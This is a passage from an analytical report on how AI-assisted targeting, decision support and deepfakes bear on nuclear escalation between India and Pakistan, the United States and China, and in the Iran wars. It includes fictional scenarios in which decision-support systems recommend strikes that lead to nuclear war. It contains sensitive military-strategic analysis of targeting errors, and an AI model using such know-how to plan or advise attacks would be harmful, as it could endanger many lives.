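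Uncrewed aircraft also help keep wars limited, because losing one leaves no dead or captured pilot. In February 2019, Modi reportedly considered firing missiles at Pakistan to get a captured pilot back, a problem India would not have had if Pakistan had shot down a drone. That June, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved a strike in reply, then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The episode suggests that leaders treat drones differently from crewed aircraft, though it did not test nuclear deterrence because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

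On the red-line model, AI-assisted targeting is almost entirely beneficial, because small strikes may become more common but wars stay limited. On the brinkmanship model, the number of clashes matters as well as the danger in each. If AI halved the danger in each clash but led to three times as many clashes, the total danger would rise by half.

Jervis thought that safety improvements would change how governments behave. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, players with better brakes would drive faster until the game was as frightening as before, so they would be no safer. Johnson applies this to AI in nuclear command, where better warning and control might lead both sides to take bolder steps. The comparison works only if a government wants to frighten its rival. If India's government mainly wants to show its own voters that it has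 punished an attack, a more precise weapon may be safer.

Drones also make it harder to know who attacked. Khan notes that a drone's model can suggest which country sent it, since India has used Israeli-made Herons, while Pakistan has used Turkish Bayraktar TB2s and Chinese CH-4s. But the launch site may be hidden or in disputed territory, and a militant group may have launched the drone. In peacetime, this uncertainty can help a government avoid a fight, because it can say it is still investigating. In a crisis, the same government may blame its rival for a strike by militants. If its air defences respond automatically, the fighting could spread before anyone has examined the wreckage.

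Precision also makes mistakes look deliberate. When bombs regularly missed by hundreds of metres, a government could believe that a hit on the wrong building was an error. If Pakistan's officers know that an Indian missile usually lands within a few metres of its target, they will tend to assume that India meant to hit whatever it hit. But the missile may have accurately hit a target that a program had wrongly identified.

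### Whether a faster war is safer

AI could make wars shorter, which might reduce the nuclear danger. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, uses a mathematical model of conventional war between nuclear powers to work out when it would. At each moment the war may end conventionally, or it may escalate by mistake into a nuclear exchange. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

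n / (n + c)

where n is the rate at which wars turn nuclear and c is the rate at which they end conventionally. The longer the war lasts, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. The figures below are only illustrations.

| War | Average length | Nuclear risk per day | Chance of ending in a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | About 48 days | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Short | About 4 days | 0.1% | 0.4% |
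| Very short, with hastier decisions | About 2 days | 0.3% | 0.6% |

AI would reduce the overall risk only if it shortened the war by a larger factor than it raised the daily risk. In the last row, it halves the war's length but triples the daily risk, so the overall risk rises. Schram leaves the added risk from rapid decisions to future research, although it may be the most important factor for AI.

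In the model, a war ends at a rate c = α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α is a constant. The rate is 4α for an even war (p = 0.5) and about 11α, nearly three times as high, for a lopsided one (p = 0.9). A war might therefore end sooner if AI gave India a large advantage, but it might not if both countries gained equally.

Schram's model covers disputes in which neither state would deliberately use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. That assumption fits a fight over mountain posts better than an Indian advance on Lahore. Pakistan built the Nasr missile for a war it was losing quickly, so it might use the missile in the kind of short, decisive war that looks safe in the model.

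AI may also remove some of the pauses that give governments time to stop a war. The Kargil war lasted about two months, which gave Nawaz Sharif time to fly to Washington and agree to withdraw. An air force that needs days to find new targets has to slow down, and diplomats can use the delay. If software supplies a hundred new targets a day, as Gospel reportedly did for Israel, commanders lose that practical reason to stop, although political leaders can still order them to.

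### Johnson's fictional wars over Taiwan

Johnson argues in a 2024 article that the ceiling in the red-line model is an illusion, and that AI in conventional weapons makes it even less reliable. AI would leave leaders less time to think, make fast operations more confusing, and cause new misunderstandings and accidents when people and machines work together. No nuclear powers have fought a war using AI on this scale, so Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional wars between the United States and China in 2030.

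In the first scenario, a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with a Chinese robotic vessel at 06:30 and sinks it. Deepfakes spread online, hackers attack American and Taiwanese military networks, and Chinese nuclear launchers start to move. At 07:20 an American decision-support system recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. China's system detects more traffic on American military networks, warns of an attack and, at 07:45, recommends hitting American bases first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree five minutes later. At 07:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and the exchange that follows kills millions. Neither side has used a fully autonomous weapon. Afterwards, the systems' designers cannot fully explain the recommendations.

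The second war begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States replies with a limited conventional strike on Yulin, a naval base that houses China's nuclear submarines. China takes this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. It strikes American forces in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the ocean off Hawaii as a warning.

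These stories partly answer the complaint that nobody explains how leaders lose control. In them, each side reacts to its software's assessment of the other, and people approve the most dangerous steps. The stories don't show how likely this sequence is, because the author chooses the ending. An author could start with the same collision but have software use the radar tracks to identify it as an accident, so that the two governments only exchange angry letters.

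If eight things have to go wrong in a row, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 43 per cent chance of happening. At 50 per cent for each step, that falls to 0.4 per cent. The story would read the same in both cases, and readers may also overestimate its likelihood. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

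Johnson acknowledges much of this, writing that the scenarios illustrate "rather than predict" and that such fiction is hard to falsify and can become contrived. He still counts them as support for the brinkmanship model, which is too strong a claim. The first story assumes that India and Pakistan have both put autonomous decision-making technology into their nuclear command networks, which neither is publicly known to have done. In the second, the Pentagon authorises a strike on a nuclear submarine base, a mistake it could have made without AI.

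### How a conventional strike could hit nuclear forces

The strike on Yulin illustrates how nuclear and conventional forces can be entangled, as they also are in India and Pakistan. With AI-assisted targeting, this entanglement might lead to a nuclear crisis. Suppose, for example, that the two countries are in the third day of a conventional war.

1. Pakistani cruise missiles have damaged two Indian airfields, and India wants to destroy the launchers before they fire again.
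2. Indian software searches drone and satellite pictures and finds a launcher for the Babur, a cruise missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The pictures do not show which kind is on board.
3. The software ranks targets by the threat they pose to Indian airfields and puts this launcher at the top. Its designers did not include the likely reaction in Islamabad. An officer with two minutes to decide approves the strike.
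4. A conventional missile destroys the launcher, which was carrying a nuclear warhead, and a radio truck that relayed orders to other nuclear units.
5. Pakistan's commanders have lost a nuclear weapon and contact with several more. They do not know whether India has made a mistake or has begun to destroy their arsenal.
6. They order the remaining launchers out of their garrisons, some with warheads.
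7. Indian sensors detect the convoys, and India's leaders hear that Pakistan's nuclear forces are on the move.

This is *inadvertent escalation*, which happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its adversary. India meant to destroy the launcher, but not to threaten Pakistan's second-strike capability.

The suspicion in step five would be reasonable. According to an older Stimson Center analysis, Pakistani planners would see Indian air power as the quickest and most accurate way to hit nuclear and conventional targets deep inside Pakistan. The analysis also warned that heavy losses in air combat might cross an unpredictable Pakistani red line. Some of Pakistan's aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so India could weaken Pakistan's nuclear force by winning conventional air battles.

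A human analyst could also misjudge the launcher, but AI differs partly in how many targets it can produce. Suppose that 2 per cent of the targets India believes to be purely conventional in fact belong to Pakistan's nuclear forces, and that the errors are independent. The chance of hitting at least one nuclear target would be 18 per cent in 10 strikes and 87 per cent in 100. Even if better software cut the error rate to 1 per cent, the chance in 100 strikes would still be 63 per cent.

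Software could also prevent some of these mistakes. It could check every proposed target against a list of suspected nuclear sites in a second, without the lapses caused by fatigue. But the list would cover only places that India knows about and wants to spare. Pakistan has good reason not to help India complete it, because the same list would be useful for a disarming strike. If Pakistan learned which places India was sparing, it could also protect conventional launchers by parking them there.

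Hackers could cause a similar crisis without destroying anything. Khan points out that an attack on communications near the nuclear command might make leaders suspect tampering with their warning data and act quickly for fear of losing the ability to act. Khan also argues that better surveillance and faster reactions make the stability–instability paradox "more pronounced". That could be true if these capabilities tempt governments into more small wars. But if surveillance makes launchers less safe, it weakens the stalemate that Snyder's paradox depends on, and the danger is closer to the one Kapur describes.

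### The strategic assurance dilemma

To keep a war limited, each side also has to convince the other that it intends to stop. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a paper for a 2026 seminar at Harvard, argues that AI will make this harder. It builds on the political scientist Reid Pauly's idea that a state may weaken its promises by strengthening its threats. If India readies more missiles to force Pakistan to act against militants, Pakistan may believe the threat more but doubt that giving in will prevent an attack.

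According to the seminar paper, AI gives each state a better view of what its rival can do but makes it less sure of the rival's reasons. More detail makes the rival look more suspicious and its reassurances less convincing, until each side interprets restraint as preparation. If India halted its air strikes for 12 hours to let diplomats talk, Pakistan with poor surveillance would mainly notice that the bombing had stopped. With better surveillance, it would also see crews refuelling aircraft and reloading launchers, which they would do whether the pause was genuine or came before a bigger attack.

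The claim that Pakistan would become less sure of India's reasons needs more support. Extra pictures do not erase what Pakistan already knew about India's intentions, though they might mislead officers who notice every alarming detail and forget that their own forces do the same things. AI in India's forces could make Pakistan less sure of India's reasons, because Pakistan might not know whether a general ordered a movement or a logistics program scheduled it.

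Better surveillance could also verify restraint, provided it detects signs that distinguish a genuine pause from preparation for an attack. Suppose Pakistan initially thinks the two are equally likely. If India refuels its aircraft in 80 per cent of genuine pauses and 90 per cent of preparations, seeing them refuelled should lower Pakistan's estimate of the chance of a genuine pause only from 50 to 47 per cent. But if India sends its tank transporters home in 60 per cent of genuine pauses and only 5 per cent of preparations, seeing them leave should raise that estimate from 50 to 92 per cent. Software that detects the transporters leaving quickly would then calm the crisis, unless India had learned to send them home to deceive Pakistan.

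Rival states have used surveillance to check compliance with agreed limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to verify their arms-control agreements, and in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In 1975, Egypt and Israel agreed to limit their forces in parts of Sinai. American aircraft regularly photographed the area, and the United States shared the results with both sides. Those checks took place in peacetime, over days or months, and the governments had agreed on what to look for. India and Pakistan would have to interpret much more ambiguous movements within hours.

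Nuclear launchers are the hardest case. Pakistan could show India that it was not preparing a nuclear strike by leaving its launchers in their garrisons, where Indian satellites could count them, but India could also destroy them most easily there.

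## What did the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 show?

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and the Indian army used AI to help find targets. As far as outsiders know, no army had used AI this way in an earlier fight between nuclear-armed states. The conflict is therefore the closest thing to a test of the arguments about AI and escalation, although the two governments still dispute basic facts about it. The most careful early account is Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), which draws on official statements, press reports, satellite images and photographs of debris. Clary, who also co-wrote the study of India's interest in counterforce, expected to have to revise the account.

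### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow near Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many survivors said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan but released little evidence tying it to the group India held responsible. Pakistan denied involvement. On 23 April, India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

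Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four were in Pakistan's Punjab province, including sites in the cities of Muridke and Bahawalpur. India had not struck so deep in Punjab since the war of 1971, and it had never used cruise missiles against Pakistan. India avoided military targets. Pakistan's air force shot down several Indian jets, apparently without either side's pilots crossing the border.

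**8 May.** India said Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places overnight. In the morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with drones and said it had knocked one out at Lahore. Pakistan's military denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw India's reply as a fresh attack. The military's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Both sides did much the same the following night. They also shelled each other across the Line of Control, where more than 50 people died during the conflict.

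On 8 May, the US vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". New intelligence then alarmed US officials, and at about 9:30 pm Indian time on 9 May, Vance phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have been preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons.

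On 10 May, Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India hit at least 11 Pakistani military sites, most of them air bases. At about 2:30 am Pakistani time, India struck Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad for the blasts to wake people there. The Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has its offices a little over a kilometre from the base.

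At 7:30 am, Reuters reported that, according to Pakistan's military, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned, but the announcement was still Pakistan's clearest nuclear signal of the conflict. Early that morning the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, who seems to have agreed then or soon afterwards to seek a ceasefire. The two armies' heads of operations agreed the ceasefire by phone at 3:30 pm Indian time, and President Trump announced it two hours later.

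The table gives the main disputes, with Clary's reading of the evidence in the last column except where the text below adds to it.

| Dispute | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Large numbers of militants unlikely, since Pakistan expected the attack |
| Indian jets lost | Some, admitted weeks later | Six | Support for up to four |
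| Pakistani drone attacks before the last night | Several hundred | None | Footage of Indian air defences firing on both nights |
| Damage to Indian bases | Limited, at four places | Major, at 15 air bases | No clear damage in satellite images |
| Who escalated on 10 May | Pakistan | India | Order of events unclear |
| What ended the fighting | Direct talks between the armies | American mediation | Both played a part |

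In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". But Indian officials say that Pakistani missiles began arriving after 1:40 am Indian time, more than an hour before India hit Nur Khan. If Dar and the Indian officials were all sincere, each government believed it was responding to the other. ORF America's *2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that India avoids the word "ceasefire" and calls the truce only an "understanding".

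### The Kirana Hills

After the attack on the air base at Sargodha, a rumour spread that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the nearby Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it. Clary found hardly any evidence for the rumour beyond false posts about radiation and videos of doubtful origin, at least one of them from a different war.

In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said India had sent loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. Each could fly for about two hours and would come down somewhere if it found nothing. One "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, according to NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor*. Chauhan was inferring the hit from pictures of smoke, though NDTV treated his remark as confirmation. Pakistan rejected the claim and said that none of its strategic assets had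 been compromised, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026).

If Chauhan is right, India hit a hill beside a suspected nuclear store without anyone choosing to. This resembles the inadvertent escalation that writers on AI worry about, but it did not require modern AI. According to NDTV, the weapon was probably an Israeli-designed Harop. Its predecessor, the Harpy, was already homing in on radar signals without a human operator in the 1990s. Pakistan is not known to have treated the impact as an attack on its arsenal, perhaps because such a small warhead could do little harm to a tunnel.

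### Where the figure of 94 per cent comes from

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, appears to have been the first official to state the 94 per cent figure publicly, at a briefing in New Delhi on 6 October 2025, five months after the fighting. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, he said the army had combined live feeds with 26 years of stored data and reached 94 per cent accuracy, which let it pinpoint where "a gun or missile unit, would be located on the border".

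The stored data covered the radio emissions and frequencies of Pakistani equipment, each item's past movements and the unit it belonged to, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. In outline, the army could intercept a signal, match it to a known type of equipment and unit, and use the unit's past movements to estimate its likely location. Drones, radars and satellites could then supply more recent evidence. Altogether, 23 applications contributed to the army's picture of the battlefield.

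Press reports of the briefing give slightly different figures. The Tribune reported "more than 94 per cent", while Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes Sahni as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" in tracking Pakistani sensors, their signatures and their units. The reports also differ on whether the army's weather app, which helped it aim long-range artillery, forecast 48 or 72 hours ahead. Asked whether AI had located infantry, Sahni spoke only of "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The army has published no test to support the accuracy figure.

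"Accuracy" might therefore mean any of several things:

- **Identification.** The software matched 94 per cent of signals to the right equipment. It might still have placed the equipment several kilometres from its true position.
- **Location.** The equipment was close to the predicted position 94 per cent of the time. How useful this is depends on what "close" means, since an error of 50 metres may not matter to a rocket battery but an error of two kilometres would.
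- **Coverage.** The software found 94 per cent of the guns that were there. It could have done this while also marking many empty fields.
- **Hits.** Ninety-four per cent of strikes destroyed the intended target. Sahni's reported words do not support this reading.

Software can find most of an enemy's guns and still mark many wrong positions. Suppose Pakistan had 100 guns near the border and the software marked 120 positions, of which 94 held a gun. It would have found 94 per cent of the guns, but 22 per cent of its marked positions would have been wrong. The army would also have needed to check the positions afterwards, and it could hardly have checked those it never photographed or fired at.

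Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, take the figure to mean that one strike in 17 may be wrong, which goes further than Sahni did. If 6 per cent of identifications are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n targets is 1 − 0.94ⁿ.

| Targets | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 11 | 0.7 | 49% |
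| 12 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 50 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 6 | 99.8% |

The chance of at least one wrong identification passes 50 per cent at 12 targets, about the number of military sites India struck on the last night. Most such errors would waste a shell or, much worse, kill civilians, without hitting a nuclear weapon. If one wrong identification in 20 fell on Pakistan's nuclear forces, the chance of hitting them at least once would be about 4 per cent in 12 strikes and 26 per cent in 100. This could happen because rockets, artillery and missiles can have similar signatures, according to an April 2026 article in South Asian Voices. Human checks would remove some errors, and Sahni said people stayed involved throughout.

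However, the errors would probably not be independent. If Pakistan swaps radios between units or leaves transmitters running in empty positions, a model that relies on an archive will make many mistakes at once, and 26 years of data would lead it to assign high confidence to the wrong answers.

The figure also has little to do with the conflict's best-known strikes, because Sahni was talking about guns and missile units near the border. Muridke, Bahawalpur and the air bases are fixed sites that India had known about for decades and could find without AI. Sahni's tools may well have helped the army's artillery, which Clary thinks took part in the attacks of 7 May near Kashmir. The other armed services could use the same data, but there is no public evidence that software picked Nur Khan as a target. Chauhan's account of the last night suggests that commanders chose the targets by discussion.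 The air force chief asked whether to hit Sargodha, and Chauhan agreed and asked for two more targets. One was Skardu, in the far north, but bad weather led the air force to attack Bholari instead.

### Fabricated audio, video and images

On 8 May a deepfake video spread in which Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, appeared to admit the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Someone had taken footage of a December 2024 press conference and added a voice that was probably AI-generated. Alt News noticed that his lips did not match the words, then found the same journalists in the same clothes and seats in the original recording (*News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*). By then News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the fake, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had reported it as true. All four later removed or rewrote their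 reports. One copy on X had about 825,000 views and no correction attached, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a London research group that tracks extremism and disinformation.

Other deepfakes showed Sharif admitting defeat, and Modi and his home minister apologising to Pakistan. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how fact-checkers tested the audio. One deepfake showed Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan". Another showed him accusing India of breaking the ceasefire and warning of nuclear war. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* traced that video to a 2020 news conference.

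The most alarming item on the list, fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, may not exist. A July 2025 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, mentioned the clip, which supposedly spread after the attack on Nur Khan. The article does not name the commander, link to the clip or cite anyone who examined it. Nazir and Imtiaz repeated the story in June 2026, citing this article. The surveys by ISD, the Reuters Institute and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM do not mention such a clip, and no fact-checker or major news organisation is known to have documented it. Until somebody produces the recording, it should not count as evidence of AI's role in the crisis.

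It is also uncertain whether AI was used to make the fake satellite images. The analyst Damien Symon showed that a picture supposedly of bomb damage at Srinagar airport did not match other images of the site, and judged it altered or misread, according to NDTV's *Little to show post Operation Sindoor, Pakistan tries hard again*. He did not say that AI had made it. BOOM debunked a forged Pakistani government letter confirming a radiation leak. The letter's many spelling mistakes suggest that a person forged it in a hurry.

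AI accounted for a fairly small share of the false material. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) counts 101 fact-checks that the site published in May, 69 of them about the conflict. Thirteen of the 101 involved AI, while 64 per cent dealt with old or unrelated material. A fact-checker's choices are not a random sample of what people saw, but the biggest hoax that ISD studied did not depend on AI either. A post claiming that Karachi's port had been destroyed drew two million views, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack there. The port's X account then reported heavy damage, but the port blamed hackers for the post. People who asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether such stories were true often got invented or outdated answers.

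### Whether anyone in power was misled

No public evidence shows that a fabricated clip or image misled anyone who could order an attack. India's air force would not have relied on a video to learn how many Pakistani jets it had shot down. A fake order to ready nuclear weapons would be harder to dismiss, since India could not quickly check every Pakistani garrison, but there is no confirmed case of one.

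Fakes could also have influenced the governments indirectly, through public pressure. Most of the popular ones portrayed the enemy as having lost or apologised. They may have fed demands to keep fighting or let people feel that their side had already won. Neither effect is easy to find in the governments' decisions.

The real Chaudhry made the oddest false claim by an official when he announced, at about 1:45 am on 10 May, that India had fired six missiles and that all of them had landed in India. No evidence supports this. Clary thinks Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of an imminent Indian attack. Such a misreading would be a warning error at a dangerous moment, though there is no sign that AI caused it.

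Outsiders may not yet know what the conflict showed. In *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (Global Southasia, October 2026), the Indian journalist Sushant Singh recalled that the world took decades to learn how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

### A limited war or a near miss

Clary's account mostly supports the view that this was a limited war. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. No crewed aircraft seems to have crossed the border, and the two armies did not fight on the ground outside Kashmir. Both governments chose their targets with some care, made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises, and stopped when they could have gone on. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, attributes this restraint to "mutual confidence". In this explanation,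 both sides fear nuclear war, so each trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

Singh describes something closer to a near miss. India hit an air base next to Pakistan's nuclear planners and perhaps a hill next to a nuclear storage site, and Pakistan had to work out what the strikes meant while they were still under way. He adds that Indian commanders were free to act with little real-time political oversight, and that the hotline between the armies reportedly failed at critical moments. Chauhan has since said that India approved more strikes on Sargodha even after Pakistan had asked for talks, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026).

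Pakistan seems to have phoned India after hearing from Rubio, which gives some support to the idea that outside pressure ended the fighting. Washington published its summary of Rubio's call with Munir at about 8:30 am Indian time, and Indian officials say Pakistan's head of operations first tried to ring his Indian counterpart at 9:15. But India had said since 7 May that it would stop if Pakistan did, so part of what Rubio needed was already in place. Clary also thinks the announcement about the National Command Authority may have prompted Rubio's call. If so, Pakistan used a nuclear signal to bring in a mediator, much as Kapur argued it would.

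The red-line model of small wars fits the first reading and the brinkmanship model fits the second, but one crisis that ended well is not enough evidence to choose between them. Clary, who documented much of the restraint, warned in the Reuters report that the attack on Nur Khan may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. The sensible conclusion is that both governments wanted a limited war and got one, though neither could tell at the time how large the margin of safety was.

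AI did little to escalate or calm the four-day conflict, which would probably have gone much the same way without it. Missile guidance, rather than target-finding software, made the long-range strikes precise. Software did not set the pace either, since India waited 15 days before attacking and the two sides mostly exchanged strikes once a night. If AI had a calming effect, it was most likely through India's air defence, which stopped most of Pakistan's drones and missiles and so spared Modi from having to retaliate for a wrecked air base. It is unclear how much AI in the Akashteer air-defence network contributed to that.

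### What both militaries have changed

Both governments claimed victory, and Singh fears that their generals now believe they can control escalation. According to South Asian Voices, the Indian government has declared it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. In June 2025 Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, who heads India's integrated defence staff, said that whoever observes, decides and acts fastest will win future wars. India's AI roadmap and surveillance satellites follow from that view. The air force also wants high-altitude platforms that can watch an area for long periods. At his October briefing, Sahni promised the army its own large language model within six months.

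Pakistan's most important change is the Army Rocket Force Command, which Sharif announced in August 2025. It is meant to handle conventional missiles in a war with India. That September, Pakistan tested the Fatah-4, a cruise missile for the new force. Its stated range of 750 kilometres is much longer than that of the missiles Pakistan fired in May. Pakistan also announced plans to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters and said China had offered it longer-range air defences and radar aircraft.

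A separate conventional rocket force could make Pakistan less likely to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan did little visible damage to Indian bases in May 2025, and a country with no good conventional reply may use nuclear weapons sooner. Keeping conventional missiles under their own command should, in principle, also help India tell them from nuclear ones. But the new launchers will move through the same countryside as the nuclear ones, and India will have strong reason to hunt them from the start of a war, so it could still destroy a nuclear launcher by mistake.

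As of early December 2026, India and Pakistan are not publicly known to have fought again on this scale. Pakistan has been at war with Afghanistan. In March 2026 its military said it had intercepted "rudimentary drones" sent by the Taliban, a day after Pakistan bombed Kabul (Crellin, 2026, *Pakistan shoots down Taliban drones after strikes on Kabul*). India's new policy on terrorism had its first serious test in November 2025, when a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. The Indian government called it a terrorist attack but did not strike Pakistan.

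## What have the wars with Iran shown about AI and deterrence in the Middle East?

The United States used AI in Iran on a far larger scale than India did in May 2025. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, its wars of 2025 and 2026 are poor evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to such an attack. They are better evidence of whether Israel's nuclear arsenal restrains its enemies, and they may have changed how other governments think about acquiring nuclear weapons.

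### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 to cripple Iran's nuclear programme and missile force. On the first night it killed several of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists. Israeli officials later told the Associated Press that they had used AI to sift intelligence when choosing people and sites to attack, and that this work began in October 2024. Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people.

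Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. On 22 June American bombers struck it with the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal, and US forces also hit Natanz and Isfahan. Iran chose a reply that made it easy for President Trump to stop. The next day it fired at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving advance notice, and nobody died there. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

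### The war that began in February 2026

The second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked while Iran and the United States were still negotiating over the nuclear programme. Its aims were wider than those of the first war, as Trump called for the overthrow of the Iranian government as well as an end to any chance of an Iranian bomb. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba later succeeded him.

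The attackers hit Natanz again in the first week. Israeli officials said they had also destroyed a secret underground weapons site, which Iran had never declared. Strikes about 12 kilometres from the Bushehr nuclear power station led the Russian company that is building new reactors there to evacuate some of its staff.

Iran showed less restraint than it had the previous June. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and it blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Some of its first targets were American radars that help to warn of missile attacks, and it destroyed at least one radar belonging to a missile-defence battery. American commanders did not fear that these attacks were the start of a nuclear strike, but an attack on warning radars could look like one between India and Pakistan.

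The war has stopped and restarted several times:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire began |
| 12–13 April | Talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports |
| 21 April | The United States extended the ceasefire indefinitely |
| Mid-June | Both governments agreed a memorandum to end the war |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapsed after Iranian attacks on merchant ships |
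| Early August | The two sides were still exchanging strikes |
| November | Quiet talks resumed |

AP reported that the June memorandum offered Iran a waiver of sanctions, not a permanent end to them. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) covers the fighting that followed. Brennan's *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by August the strait had become the main flashpoint and Trump had again pulled back from resuming major strikes.

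Trump's party then did very badly in the November midterm elections. Shortly afterwards, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026), he gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another big round of fighting. Ten days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the nuclear inspectors (Murphy). As of early December there is no settlement, and inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025.

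### The missiles that landed near Dimona

On 21 March 2026 an air strike hit Natanz. Within hours, Iranian missiles got past Israel's defences and struck Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near the nuclear research centre where Israel is thought to make plutonium for its weapons. CBS News' *2 Iranian strikes on towns near Israel's main nuclear research center* (2026) reports that this was the first time in the war that Iran had targeted the centre. Nobody died, which Netanyahu attributed to luck. The health ministry counted 116 people injured in Arad and 64 in Dimona, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026).

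The Iranian news agency Tasnim called the missiles retaliation for Natanz. But it is unclear who bombed Natanz that day. Israel denied it, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If Israel's denial was true, Iran either retaliated against the wrong enemy or didn't care which of its two enemies had bombed the site.

It is also unclear what the missile crews were aiming at. Iran said the target was the research centre, and the IAEA had no indication of damage there. Dimona is more than 10 kilometres from the centre, which would be a very large miss. Iran may have aimed at the towns and relied on Dimona's association with Israel's nuclear programme to send a message. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said that Israel's failure to stop missiles in such a well-defended area was "a sign of entering a new phase of the battle".

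*Dimona residents take stock after Iran missile strike* (Krämer, 2026) reports that people in Dimona had long seen the research centre next door as a guarantee of their safety. They presumably assumed that nobody would dare to attack there. Iranian state media renewed the threat in November, when Press TV's *How renewed US-Israeli aggression against Iran could put Israeli nuclear infrastructure* (2026) warned that more attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities could expose Israel's to "crushing" missile strikes.

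Iran, which has no bomb, seems to be trying to deter attacks on its nuclear sites by threatening Israel's. A hit on the reactor at Dimona could spread radioactive material over southern Israel. It would not disarm Israel, whose existing warheads are probably stored elsewhere. But Israel publishes no nuclear doctrine, so Iran's leaders cannot know how it would respond to such a strike, and the Israeli cabinet may not have decided.

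### What Maven did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is a much broader decision-support system built by the American company Palantir. In Iran, it collected and combined information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources for the people choosing targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

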